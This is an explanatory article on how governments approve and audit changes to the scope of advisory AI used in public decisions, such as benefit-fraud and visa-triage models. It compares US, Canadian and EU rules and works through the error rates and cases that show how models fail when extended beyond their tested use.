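# Multi-party approval and independent audit for changing the scope of government decision-support AI

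## Government advisory AI and the scope it is approved for

Multi-party approval and independent audit are two safeguards that governments can place on the AI systems that advise their officials. Both apply when an agency has tested and approved a system for one job and someone wants to use it for another. For example, a model that ranks housing claims might be used for disability claims, or a tool that sorts visa applications for closer reading might begin to influence which ones are rejected.

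A decision-support system, or advisory system, is software that gives officials a score, forecast, ranking or recommendation to use in making a decision. The technique can be simple. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists some immigration tools that run only on rules written by officers and others that also use advanced analytics. For a routine visitor-visa application from abroad, the software approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks whether anything bars the applicant from entering Canada and makes the final decision.

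### Why advice shapes the decision

Advisory software can significantly affect a decision before the official responsible for it forms a view. For example, an office that can check only some of its claims will probably start at the top of a ranked list and never consider the claims at the bottom. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* accordingly treats a decision as partly automated whenever a system gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation during the process, even if the officer makes the final decision.

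Advice also influences the person who reads it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes several ways this happens. A system's output frames the options that an official considers, and officials defer to it when the calculation looks beyond their competence. They may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Police in Durham, England, had full authority to decide between custody and rehabilitation, yet frequently followed the risk category their software produced. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation".

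The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment it describes, participants corrected fewer of the software's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

Agencies can design reviews so that staff have less reason to defer to a model's score. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who reviews a request does not see its risk rating or know that a model referred it. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so that a referral alone reveals little. These measures remove much of the reason to defer to the score, but the model still helps determine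 whose advance is delayed for review.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much weight officials give to a system's output. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examines the public lists in which US agencies describe their AI. Entries often named who could review or correct an output, but seldom explained how officials weighed it against other evidence. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Canada's register, which describes technical capabilities much better than the human judgment around them. Given this gap, a system's advisory role is a weak reason to approve a change without scrutiny, and the EDPS's proposed working rule seems sensible. Under that rule, an organisation should oversee a system as if it were acting alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

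### The five elements of modelling scope

A system's modelling scope is what an agency has approved it to model, and for what purpose. It has five elements: the people or things covered, the data used, the quantity predicted, the decision informed and the bodies that use the system. A change to any of these is a change of scope, even if the software stays the same. Laws and official guides differ on what counts as a change of scope.

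Canada's immigration department (IRCC) provides an example of a change in the people a system covers. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the department began using analytics in 2018 to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it extended the practice to all other countries. It updated the two existing models and added a third for applicants from those countries, so the expansion changed the models as well as the people covered.

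An advisory tool can use data from well beyond the case it is assessing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens every regulated shipment offered for import with a tool called PREDICT, according to FDA's *Entry Screening Systems and Tools*. A privacy document from HHS, the US health department, lists the tool's data sources as recalls, factory inspections, laboratory results, past refusals and recorded violations. Adding or removing a source would change the tool's scope even if the same shipments went through the same screening.

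The quantity a tool predicts is easy to misdescribe. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The county's human services department explains that the model behind the score estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The department's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. These quantities differ because a child can come to harm without any judge hearing of it. A screener who reads the score as the likelihood of harm is using the tool for a prediction it does not make.

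A British visa tool that rated applications by colour was authorised only to sort them by how much scrutiny a caseworker should give them. The campaign group Foxglove argued that the ratings also swayed outcomes, because a caseworker who sees a red rating looks for reasons to refuse. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that Foxglove pointed to the gap in success rates between red and green applications. That gap alone doesn't show whether the ratings swayed outcomes, since a tool that sorted applications accurately would produce one too. The government withdrew the tool before a court could rule.

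The bodies that use a system need not be the ones that built it. DWP scores every live housing-benefit claim and sends the results each month to local councils, which carry out the reviews. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), councils may depart from the score order and apply local knowledge. One file can therefore be used in many different ways, and each new user has its own staff, habits and legal powers.

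### A hypothetical benefit model

The running example is a hypothetical case loosely modelled on that scheme. An agency has a model that ranks housing-benefit claims for a document check. Staff work down the list, ask claimants for papers such as a tenancy agreement or bank statements, and correct the award if it is wrong. The agency tested and approved the model for this job. Managers now propose (a) extending the model to disability benefit and (b) suspending payment automatically when the model flags a claim.

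| Element of scope | Current approval | Proposal (a): disability benefit | Proposal (b): automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Housing-benefit claimants | Disability-benefit claimants too | Unchanged |
| Data used | Housing claims and payment records | Disability claims, perhaps medical records | Unchanged |
| Quantity predicted | Chance that a check finds a wrong award | Same words, but other rules define a wrong award | Unchanged |
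| Decision informed | Which housing claims staff check first | Which disability claims they check first as well | Whether payment stops |
| Bodies using it | Housing-benefit office | Disability-benefit office too | Unchanged |

Proposal (a) looks like a modest extension but changes all five elements. Proposal (b) changes only one, and the programmers might not have to change the model itself, yet it is arguably more drastic. A ranking only puts claims in order, but for suspensions somebody must choose a score above which people lose their money. A claimant whom the model wrongly ranks near the top now has to find some documents, but under (b) the same mistake could cost them the month's rent. No official would review the score before the suspension, so the system would no longer be advisory at that step.

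In the real scheme, suspension follows a resident's failure to respond rather than their selection for review. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns residents that the council will suspend a claim if they fail to complete a review within one month. The council also tells residents that selection does not mean it suspects them of anything, which would be hard to believe if selection itself stopped the payment.

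### Who takes part

The programme office, which runs the benefit checks in the hypothetical agency, wants the change. Its managers expect both proposals to save money. They know the daily work best and have the most to gain from approval.

Builders make and adapt the model. They may be the agency's own staff, as with DWP's advances model, or outsiders, as in Allegheny County, which hired a team of academics led from Auckland University of Technology. A vendor usually has a commercial interest in wider use of its model.

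Lawyers ask whether the agency has the power to do what it proposes, such as stopping a payment without first hearing from the claimant. Privacy officers ask whether it may use records that people provided for another purpose. According to the Government of Canada's guide, a department that significantly modifies a system may have to update the legal advice, the privacy assessment and the security assessment.

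In *Basic information*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) assigns assessment and approval to separate roles. An assessing officer completes the assessment and coordinates the process, and an approving officer with suitable authority approves the result, including its risk ratings. The DTA lists the system's accountable owner as a third role.

An independent reviewer from outside the team examines the proposal, and an outside auditor comes later, usually from a body that does not answer to the agency. For Britain's benefit models, that body is the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending. Allegheny County commissioned two academics to judge the ethics of its tool, a consulting firm to study how the county introduced it, and a Stanford researcher to measure its effects on accuracy and on disparities between groups. Claimants hold none of these roles, although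 they bear most of the harm from a bad decision.

### From proposal to use

Three definitions fix what these people do. Multi-party approval is a rule that a change takes effect only when two or more people or bodies with separate responsibilities have agreed to it. Independent review is an examination of a proposed change, before approval, by someone who did not build the system and does not gain from its approval. An audit is a later examination of whether the system and its approvals match what the records and rules require. In the hypothetical agency they fall into this order:

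1. The programme office writes a proposal that describes each of the five elements before and after the change.
2. With the builders, it prepares an impact assessment, a written account of the system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards. Lawyers and privacy officers give their opinions.
3. The builders test the model on the new claims, or for the new decision, without touching anyone's payments.
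4. The independent reviewer examines the proposal, the assessment and the test results, and reports in writing.
5. The approving official and at least one other party with a separate responsibility, such as the head of the disability-benefit office, each decide whether to agree.
6. The agency puts the change into use.
7. The outside auditor checks the running system and the trail of approvals behind it.

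Consultation at step 2 is easy to confuse with approval at step 5, but a lawyer whose advice the approving official may ignore has no vote. If the agency wants the lawyer's objection to stop a change, it must name the lawyer as an approver in its rule. The same applies to the reviewer, who ordinarily only reports and recommends.

In broad terms, Canadian departments first rate a system's risk and then, unless the risk is low, complete a peer review before using it, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*. GCcollab's *Peer review statement of work template*, for hiring reviewers, suggests asking them to assess the technical and ethical aspects of both the system and its impact assessment. The department itself selects the reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so there is some doubt about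 how independent they can be.

Managers may not realize that a pilot can already count as use. A pilot that suspends the payments of fifty real claimants, for example, belongs at step 6. The Government of Canada also counts a pilot as live once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

By the time a system is audited, it has already affected people. The NAO wrote about DWP's advances model while it was in operation, and the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* records the department's conclusion that it was reasonable to keep the model running. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports the auditor's warning that such models carry an inherent risk of bias towards selecting people from legally protected groups. Such findings can change what an agency does next, but they cannot undo the weeks a claimant has already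 spent without money. An audit therefore protects current claimants only to the extent that officials expect it and act accordingly.

### Error and misuse

A change of scope can do harm in two ways. The first is error, where people make a change in good faith and it turns out to be unsound or unlawful. For example, the managers might wrongly believe that the signs of a doubtful housing claim also identify a doubtful disability claim, or that the law lets them suspend payments based on a score. Both would be errors, regardless of how much damage they caused.

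Misuse is a change that someone knowingly makes to serve an unauthorised purpose. A manager might push through automatic suspension, knowing that many people will give up their claims rather than contest it, and present the result as fraud prevention. An official might use the ranking to single out residents of one district for pressure.

A proposal to change the system's scope can look the same from outside whether its sponsors are honestly mistaken or intend misuse. Misuse is harder for the safeguards to catch. Honest managers will give the reviewer any data that might show they are wrong, but a manager intent on misuse writes the proposal, chooses what to attach, and has every reason to leave out whatever would reveal that intent.

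## What counts as a change of scope

Approval and review start only when somebody recognises that a change needs them. If managers in the hypothetical agency treat automatic suspension as a settings update, they write no proposal, and the reviewer and approvers never hear of it. The United States, Canada and the European Union have each defined which changes count, in different ways.

### Three official definitions

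In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, addresses changes of scope in a 2025 memorandum. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition expressly includes significant changes of context, scope or intended purpose.

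An official can apply this test by rereading the old evaluation. Suppose the housing model's test report found that 60 of every 100 flagged claims had been paid correctly. That was tolerable when a flag meant a request for documents. Under proposal (b), automatic suspension, 60 of every 100 suspensions would stop payments to people who were owed the money. The old report now misleads its readers, so the proposal is a significant modification even though the model is unchanged.

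The memorandum requires agencies to plan for reassessment only where AI is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. The passage on reassessment also refers to modifications "to an underlying AI system", which an agency could read as excluding a new use of unchanged software, although the definition itself suggests otherwise. The memorandum does not cover software that follows only human-written rules, whereas Canada's directive can.

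The Government of Canada relies on examples. Its guide gives two lists, neither of them exhaustive:

| Counts as a modification | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Upgrading the system's analysis or functioning | Regular maintenance |
| Changing which clients it affects | Retraining with no significant effect on analysis or functioning |
| Using it for a related service | Security patches |
| Using it for a different service, including at another department | Moving it unchanged to a new host, such as the cloud |

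The formal purpose of the lists is to determine when a system from before April 2020 comes under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. For newer systems, a department that makes a significant modification must check that the system still complies, which in practice means a new impact assessment. A manager can check a proposal against the lists in a minute. Proposal (a), the extension to disability benefit, matches at least two entries in the left-hand column. Proposal (b) doesn't clearly match any of them, because the clients and the service stay the same. It would have to come under the guide's more general statement that a system becomes new when a change to its scope or functionality could affect the decision.

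The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" by reference to the provider's original assessment of a system. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Before releasing a high-risk system, such as one for certain uses in education, employment or policing, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose the provider assessed. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording.

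*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, and that an outside party that made the modification becomes its provider. An agency that alters a purchased model could therefore take on the vendor's legal duties.

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider, even if the software does not change. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general chat system and becomes its provider by using a prompt template to make it rank job applicants.

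The Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so much depends on what those documents say. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor that assessed its model for "benefit claims" has a stronger case that disability claims were always included than one that assessed it for "housing-benefit claims". Schnurr also finds the Act ambiguous where a purpose expands within a single listed use. If both benefits fall under the same entry in the Act's list, proposal (a) may be harder to classify in the EU than in Canada.

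The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both tests unchanged. It postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and spelled out what an original provider must give a new one, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin have a grace period, which a significant change to their design can end. Since the amending law refers to design, it is doubtful whether a change of use alone would end the grace period.

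### Function creep and drift

All three definitions work best when there is an identifiable change to examine, which function creep often lacks. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) summarises Koops's 2021 account of function creep, in which a system gradually expands beyond its original mandate without an explicit decision, making the expansion hard to detect or control.

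In the hypothetical agency, a fraud team might ask for a copy of the monthly housing list. A local council might then use the list to plan home visits, and its licensing staff might use the scores to choose which landlords to inspect. Each step sounds reasonable, and nobody decides to turn a model for document checks into a general measure of suspicion. The definitions could cover several of these steps, since the list now informs new decisions in new offices, but somebody would first have to report them as changes.

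Dedyaev argues that a system can also drift while its stated purpose stays the same. Welfare software often both helps and polices claimants, and the balance between these functions can shift. Dedyaev judges the balance mainly by who bears the consequences of a false alarm. In a system oriented towards support, the state bears them, for example by helping someone who did not need it, whereas in one oriented towards control, the claimant loses money or has to fight an accusation.

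New York's fraud detection for unemployment insurance began as an emergency measure in 2020 and became permanent. Claimants kept a formal right of appeal throughout, but Dedyaev finds that the appeal board came to presume guilt, the agency could find fraud without proving intent, and claimants could not reach a live agent. One proposed reason for such drift is that agencies can count and advertise the results of control more easily than the harm they have prevented. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when the state comptroller audited it.

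This evidence shows that drift is possible, but not how common it is. The six cases were chosen because each illustrated part of the argument, Dedyaev coded them alone, and records are fuller where drift led to open conflict. In the New York case, the state also made an ordinary change of scope when it extended the system to an adjacent programme. Another case, Michigan's unemployment software MiDAS, falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, but its designers had built it to detect fraud from the start. A homelessness-prevention system in Los Angeles County did not drift, despite tight budgets and political pressure.

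Drift can leave all five elements of modelling scope unchanged. The housing model might at first help staff find underpayments as well as overpayments. After a budget cut, managers might reward staff only for money recovered, and appeals might take twice as long. The claimants, data, prediction, decision and office would all stay the same, so this would not be a change of scope as defined here, though it could still make the original approval out of date.

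The US definition comes closest to covering drift, because it includes changes in the conditions of use. The EU has a partial substitute. Before first using most listed high-risk systems, a public body must assess their effects on fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It must update that assessment if it considers that any of this has changed.

### Hard cases

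The table applies the definitions to seven cases. The answers are interpretations of the texts. For the EU, each system is assumed to be high-risk, except in the language-model case.

| Case | US memorandum | Canada's guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | If old evaluations now mislead | If the effect on functioning is significant | If unplanned and compliance is affected |
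| Lower flagging threshold | Yes, if impact changes enough | Not listed, but the general statement probably applies | Depends on what the provider planned for |
| Vendor replaces the model | Yes, if impact changes enough | Yes, if it upgrades analysis or functioning | If unplanned and compliance is affected |
| Language model asked a new kind of question | Yes, if the purpose changes significantly | Yes, once the answer supports a decision about a client | Unclear |
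| Reuse by another agency | If the context differs significantly | Yes, listed by name | Not if the purpose and system stay the same |
| Population changes around an unchanged system | Unclear, but monitoring must look for it | Probably not | No, though other duties apply |
| Ten small changes | Yes, if compared with the last evaluation | No rule for adding them up | No rule for adding them up |

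Agencies often have to test a change before they can classify it, as retraining shows. Schnurr describes a firm that regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy between demographic groups. The firm cannot know whether that has happened until it compares the old and new versions. An agency that labels every retraining as maintenance, and so skips the comparison, is assuming that no such shift has occurred. The EU also exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

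Lowering a model's cut-off can do a lot of damage without changing the model. Suppose the housing model scores 100,000 claims and flags 5,000, of which 2,000 turn out to have been paid incorrectly. Managers then lower the cut-off, and the model flags 15,000, of which 3,600 were paid incorrectly. The number of correctly paid claimants who face a check rises from 3,000 to 11,400, and their share of all flags rises from 60% to 76%. None of the five elements has changed, but the old evaluation is now badly misleading, so the US definition should apply. Under the EU test, much depends on whether the provider assessed a range of cut-offs. Schnurr's version of the case is ambiguous for this reason, because the firm lowers its cut-off through a settings screen that the vendor supplied.

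When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the agency's main difficulty may be finding out. Schnurr notes that the AI Act contains little about how organisations along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. An agency can regularly run a fixed set of test claims, since a sudden change in the scores would reveal a replacement. OMB requires something similar before deployment. An agency with no access to a vendor's code or model must test in other ways, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs.

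An update can also affect systems that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's surgical risk model feeds a second system that decides when to raise an alarm about a ward patient. The risk model's vendor retunes it under a plan declared in advance, and its scores for elderly patients improve. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those used to validate it, and may perform worse. Patients may face a new risk even though neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. A benefit model that uses another department's fraud score would have the same weakness.

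General-purpose language models are harder still, because a single typed question can change the use. If the agency gives its staff an assistant for drafting letters, a caseworker could ask it whether a claimant's bank statements suggest undeclared income. Canada's guide handles this case well, because the same assistant can fall inside or outside the directive depending on the question. The answer about bank statements counts as partial automation, while a summary of a news article for colleagues does not.

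The EU test is hard to apply here because a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare against. Schnurr considers recruitment staff who rank candidates themselves but use an assistant to summarise or compare CVs, and finds it unclear whether their employer has changed the system's purpose. A strict reading would make many ordinary users providers under the law. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports a draft position that could move some responsibility to vendors. Under this draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the vendor presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's own examples promote such uses.

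The three governments differ most clearly on reuse by another agency. Canada names it as a modification. The US memorandum directs agencies to share custom-built models across government, with some exceptions, and to reuse assessments of AI performance. This saves money, but an assessment based on one agency's claimants may be a poor guide to how the system performs for another's. The receiving agency would have to notice the difference and treat it as a significant change of context. In the EU, a second public body does not modify a system by using it for its assessed purpose. That body may still need its own assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, although it can rely on an earlier one in similar cases.

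The population can also change without any action by the agency. A recession might bring many self-employed people into housing benefit for the first time, with irregular incomes that the model rarely saw in training. Canada's entry on changing the client population fits a deliberate extension, such as the spread of visa sorting from two countries to all the others, but it fits a recession poorly because the department has modified nothing. The US definition uses the word "update", which also suggests a deliberate act, but OMB separately requires monitoring designed to detect changes in context and data. In the EU, a public body that notices the shift should update its account of who is affected. These duties matter because managers won't submit a proposal for a change they didn't make.

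Small changes can add up unnoticed when reviewers compare each new version only with the one before. Suppose each of ten updates raises the number of wrongly flagged claimants by 5%. The total rises by about 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. If the agency instead compares each version with the last independently assessed one, and investigates any rise above 20%, the fourth update will trigger an investigation. The US test can support this approach because it depends on whether earlier evaluations have become misleading.

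Schnurr suggests that EU regulators consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. Schnurr also warns about the extra burden and argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules so that providers keep improving their systems. CERRE's series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules. The argument is still reasonable, because reviewers who must examine every security patch will have less time for proposal (b).

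### Who decides whether a change counts

In all three systems, the organisation that wants the change usually makes the first judgment. Canadian departments check their own modified systems, though a central team offers advice. In the EU, providers classify their own systems under the supervision of public authorities, which can order corrections if they later disagree.

US agencies also decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact and whether a modification is significant. OMB lists uses that it presumes are high-impact. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must explain this in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the conclusion at any time, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB's memorandum sets out no comparable procedure for deciding that a modification is not significant. The Chief AI Officer is not entirely neutral, because the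 job includes promoting the use of AI.

The programme office in the hypothetical agency has a conflict of interest when it classifies its own change. Calling the change significant means a new impact assessment, an independent review and probably months of delay, while calling it maintenance lets the office go ahead at once. This can affect even honest managers' judgment, since many of the hard cases have two defensible answers. A wrong classification is also hard to discover later, because a change that never entered the approval process leaves no proposal or review for an auditor to read.

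More detailed rules would make it harder to classify a change in whichever way is convenient. Schnurr recommends listing changes that do and do not count, drawing on European guidance for medical software, which pairs such examples with a decision flowchart. An agency could also have someone outside the programme office classify changes, and log every change, however minor, with a date and a reason. An auditor could then sample the entries marked as maintenance and check whether the small changes together amount to a change of scope. The log would still not show drift or changes in the population, because the agency would have made no change to record. To find those, the agency has to keep checking whom the model flags and what happens to them afterwards.

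## Errors when a model is used beyond what it was tested for

Test results describe how a model performs on particular claims and for a particular decision. Honest managers who extend the model to other claims or decisions usually assume that the results still hold. That assumption can be wrong even if the model works exactly as well as before.

### A different error rate

Suppose that 10% of housing claims contain a serious error. The model flags 80% of those claims and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Managers then adopt proposal (a) and apply the model to disability benefit, where only 1% of claims contain a serious error. Assume that the model distinguishes correct claims from those with serious errors just as well there.

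| | Housing benefit | Disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Claims with a serious error | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Right flags (80% of those) | 8,000 | 800 |
| Correct claims | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Wrong flags (10% of those) | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 7.5% |

Most claims are correct for both benefits, so the number of wrong flags barely changes, but there are only a tenth as many errors to find. The share of flagged files in which staff find a problem falls from almost half to about one in 13.

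In general, the share of flags that are right is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the error rate among claims, s is the share of errors that the model flags and f is the share of correct claims that it flags. For 47% of disability benefit flags to be right again, the model would have to flag fewer than 1% of correct claims instead of 10%, while still catching 80% of errors. Raising the cut-off for flagging a claim reduces wrong flags, but the model then normally misses more errors.

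Two common performance measures would not reveal this problem, because both are better for disability claims than for housing claims, even though more than nine in ten disability flags are wrong. The model classifies 89% of housing claims and 89.9% of disability claims correctly. A flagged housing claim is 4.7 times as likely to contain an error as a randomly chosen one, and a flagged disability claim is 7.5 times as likely. DWP uses a measure of the second kind when it reports that its advances model is around three times more effective than a random control group. That figure shows that the model does better than random selection, but not how many of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

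Overpayment rates for real benefits differ by similar amounts. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department overpaid 15 in 100 Housing Benefit claims in the year to March 2026. The figure was 3 in 100 for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, and 2 in 100 for the older Disability Living Allowance. If a model had the accuracy assumed above, 59% of its flags would be correct for Housing Benefit, 20% for PIP and 14% for Disability Living Allowance. The overpayment rates include small overpayments, so the figures for serious errors would be lower. The PIP rate was 1 in 100 a year earlier, so the rate can also change a lot within one benefit.

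Before approval, staff can find out whether the error rate is different for disability claims by checking a random sample by hand. A sample of 1,000 is enough here, because if staff found ten errors, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%, far below 10%. Using the rate from a similar benefit takes less work, and the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) notes that DWP typically does this for benefits it has never measured. That may be tolerable in national accounts, where sampling covered 91% of benefit spending. An approver of proposal (a) who used the housing rate would miss the difference in error rates.

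### Data that mean something else

The assumption that the model stays equally accurate is probably too generous. It learned which patterns in housing records go with errors, and the same patterns may mean something else in another benefit. DWP attributes more than 40% of the money overpaid on Housing Benefit to undeclared savings and other assets, while more than 70% of the money overpaid on PIP goes to claimants who did not report that their needs had lessened. A growing bank balance is therefore a useful warning sign in a housing claim, but it matters little for PIP, which does not depend on savings. Years without a reported change might point to an undeclared pay rise in a housing claim but a lifelong condition in a PIP claim. If the model caught only 30% of PIP errors and still flagged 10% of correct claims, only 3% of the claims it flagged would contain errors.

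This can also happen within a single benefit. Test Valley Borough Council says DWP asked it to review only pension-age claims for 2026/27. DWP notes that private pensions and annuities tend to contribute more to these claimants' overpayments. Test results for claimants of all ages would not show how well a model performs for this group.

Moving a model to another place raises the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial. Some courts offer services that lower this risk. A model trained on records from before a court introduced these services will overestimate the risk afterwards. Koepke and Robinson called such results "zombie predictions" in 2018. A model moved from a court without the services to one that has them would also overestimate the risk.

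The most direct evidence is a trial run on past disability claims for which staff have already established the correct outcome, with separate results for each large group of claimants. Agencies often lack such records because they know the outcome only for claims that somebody chose to check. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes a method for estimating a model's performance in a new population from such incomplete records. On hospital records, its estimates were closer to the model's true performance than those from methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the different mix of patients. The method assumes that people with the same recorded data have the same risk in both populations. It could therefore help when the new claimants are older or poorer, but not when the same bank balance indicates a different risk in the new population.

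### A proxy that no longer fits

Many models predict a proxy, an outcome that is easier to record than the one officials care about. The British housing model predicts the chance of a "change of circumstance", according to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020). That can be a reasonable proxy for overpayment in housing benefit, where DWP found 15 in 100 claims overpaid and 3 in 100 underpaid. In Disability Living Allowance, 2 in 100 were overpaid and 7 in 100 underpaid. A model that was good at finding wrong awards in that benefit would mostly find people who were underpaid, and under proposal (b) the agency would stop their payments.

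The definition of an error can also differ between benefits. DWP's headline figure for PIP excludes overpayments that claimants could not reasonably have known to report. These came to 3.6% of PIP spending, compared with 2.3% for the overpayments in the headline figure. A model trained on data that included them would detect something quite different.

This problem is well known in criminal justice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that studies of risk tools often measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Many crimes go unreported, and the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with local police resources. A tool could therefore appear to find more dangerous people in one city than another only because the first city has more police officers. According to the review, outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court,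 are more reliable.

Before approval, staff need to check the proxy by measuring the real outcome in a sample from the new group and comparing the two. For proposal (a), specialists could fully reassess several hundred disability awards and record whether each was too high, too low or correct.

### Two models that did worse in use

Amsterdam tested its welfare model with unusual care, but the model still failed in live use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the system, Smart Check, which scored applications on 15 pieces of information and sent those above a cut-off to an investigator. The city trained it on past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, but they flagged only about 7% of claimants in their ordinary work.

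The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. The builders then changed how much weight each group's past cases had in training, and most of the gap disappeared. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a staff member could.

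From June to August 2023, the model screened every incoming application. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but those started by the model's flags were barely more likely to find a problem than those started by staff. The city shelved the project that November.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which is unsurprising because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The evidence also has limits, because the city ran the analyses on Lighthouse's behalf to protect applicants' privacy and could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

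The city's choice of fairness measure may have made its tests less reliable. The city tried to equalise the proportion of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. That proportion depends partly on how many people in the group have correct claims, so it can change even when the model does not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness measures stay constant when only the share of incorrect claims within each group changes, while others can change. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues that auditors should recalculate their benchmark for the population they are auditing and justify any threshold they bring from elsewhere.

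Britain's housing-benefit model also did worse after its pilot. In 2019, 16 councils reviewed claims that the model had scored as high or medium risk. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reports that 64% of the high-risk reviews changed the claimant's entitlement, compared with 22% of the medium-risk ones. It called the model a good predictor and funded up to 200,000 reviews across the country over six months. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, found that after three years of national use only about one in three reviewed claimants was receiving the wrong amount, and that the needless checks had cost about £4.4 million.

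The cause of this fall is unclear. Councils may have worked further down the list than in the pilot, or corrected the worst claims early. The caseload was also changing as claimants moved to Universal Credit, and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Still, anyone who approved the national scheme based on the pilot's results would have expected about twice as many useful reviews as the scheme delivered.

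### A check that becomes a penalty

Suppose the agency adopts both proposals and suspends payment whenever the model flags a disability claim. It would stop payments to 10,700 people, 9,900 of whom would have no serious error in their claims. If staff could review 500 cases a week, they would need more than 21 weeks to clear the queue, and the average wait would be nearly 11 weeks. If each claim paid £100 a week, the agency would withhold more than £10 million from people who were entitled to it.

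DWP has suspended payments on a larger scale. In May 2020 it set up a Risk Review Team to act on Universal Credit claims that its intelligence service considered a high fraud risk, partly because organised criminals were exploiting rules relaxed during the pandemic. Stevens's *Risky business*, an article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), reports that the department had suspended 174,000 claims by February 2022 and lifted the suspension on 5,346 of them. These figures do not show how many of the suspended claimants were innocent. When an MP asked what had happened to the remaining cases, the department replied that finding out would cost too much.

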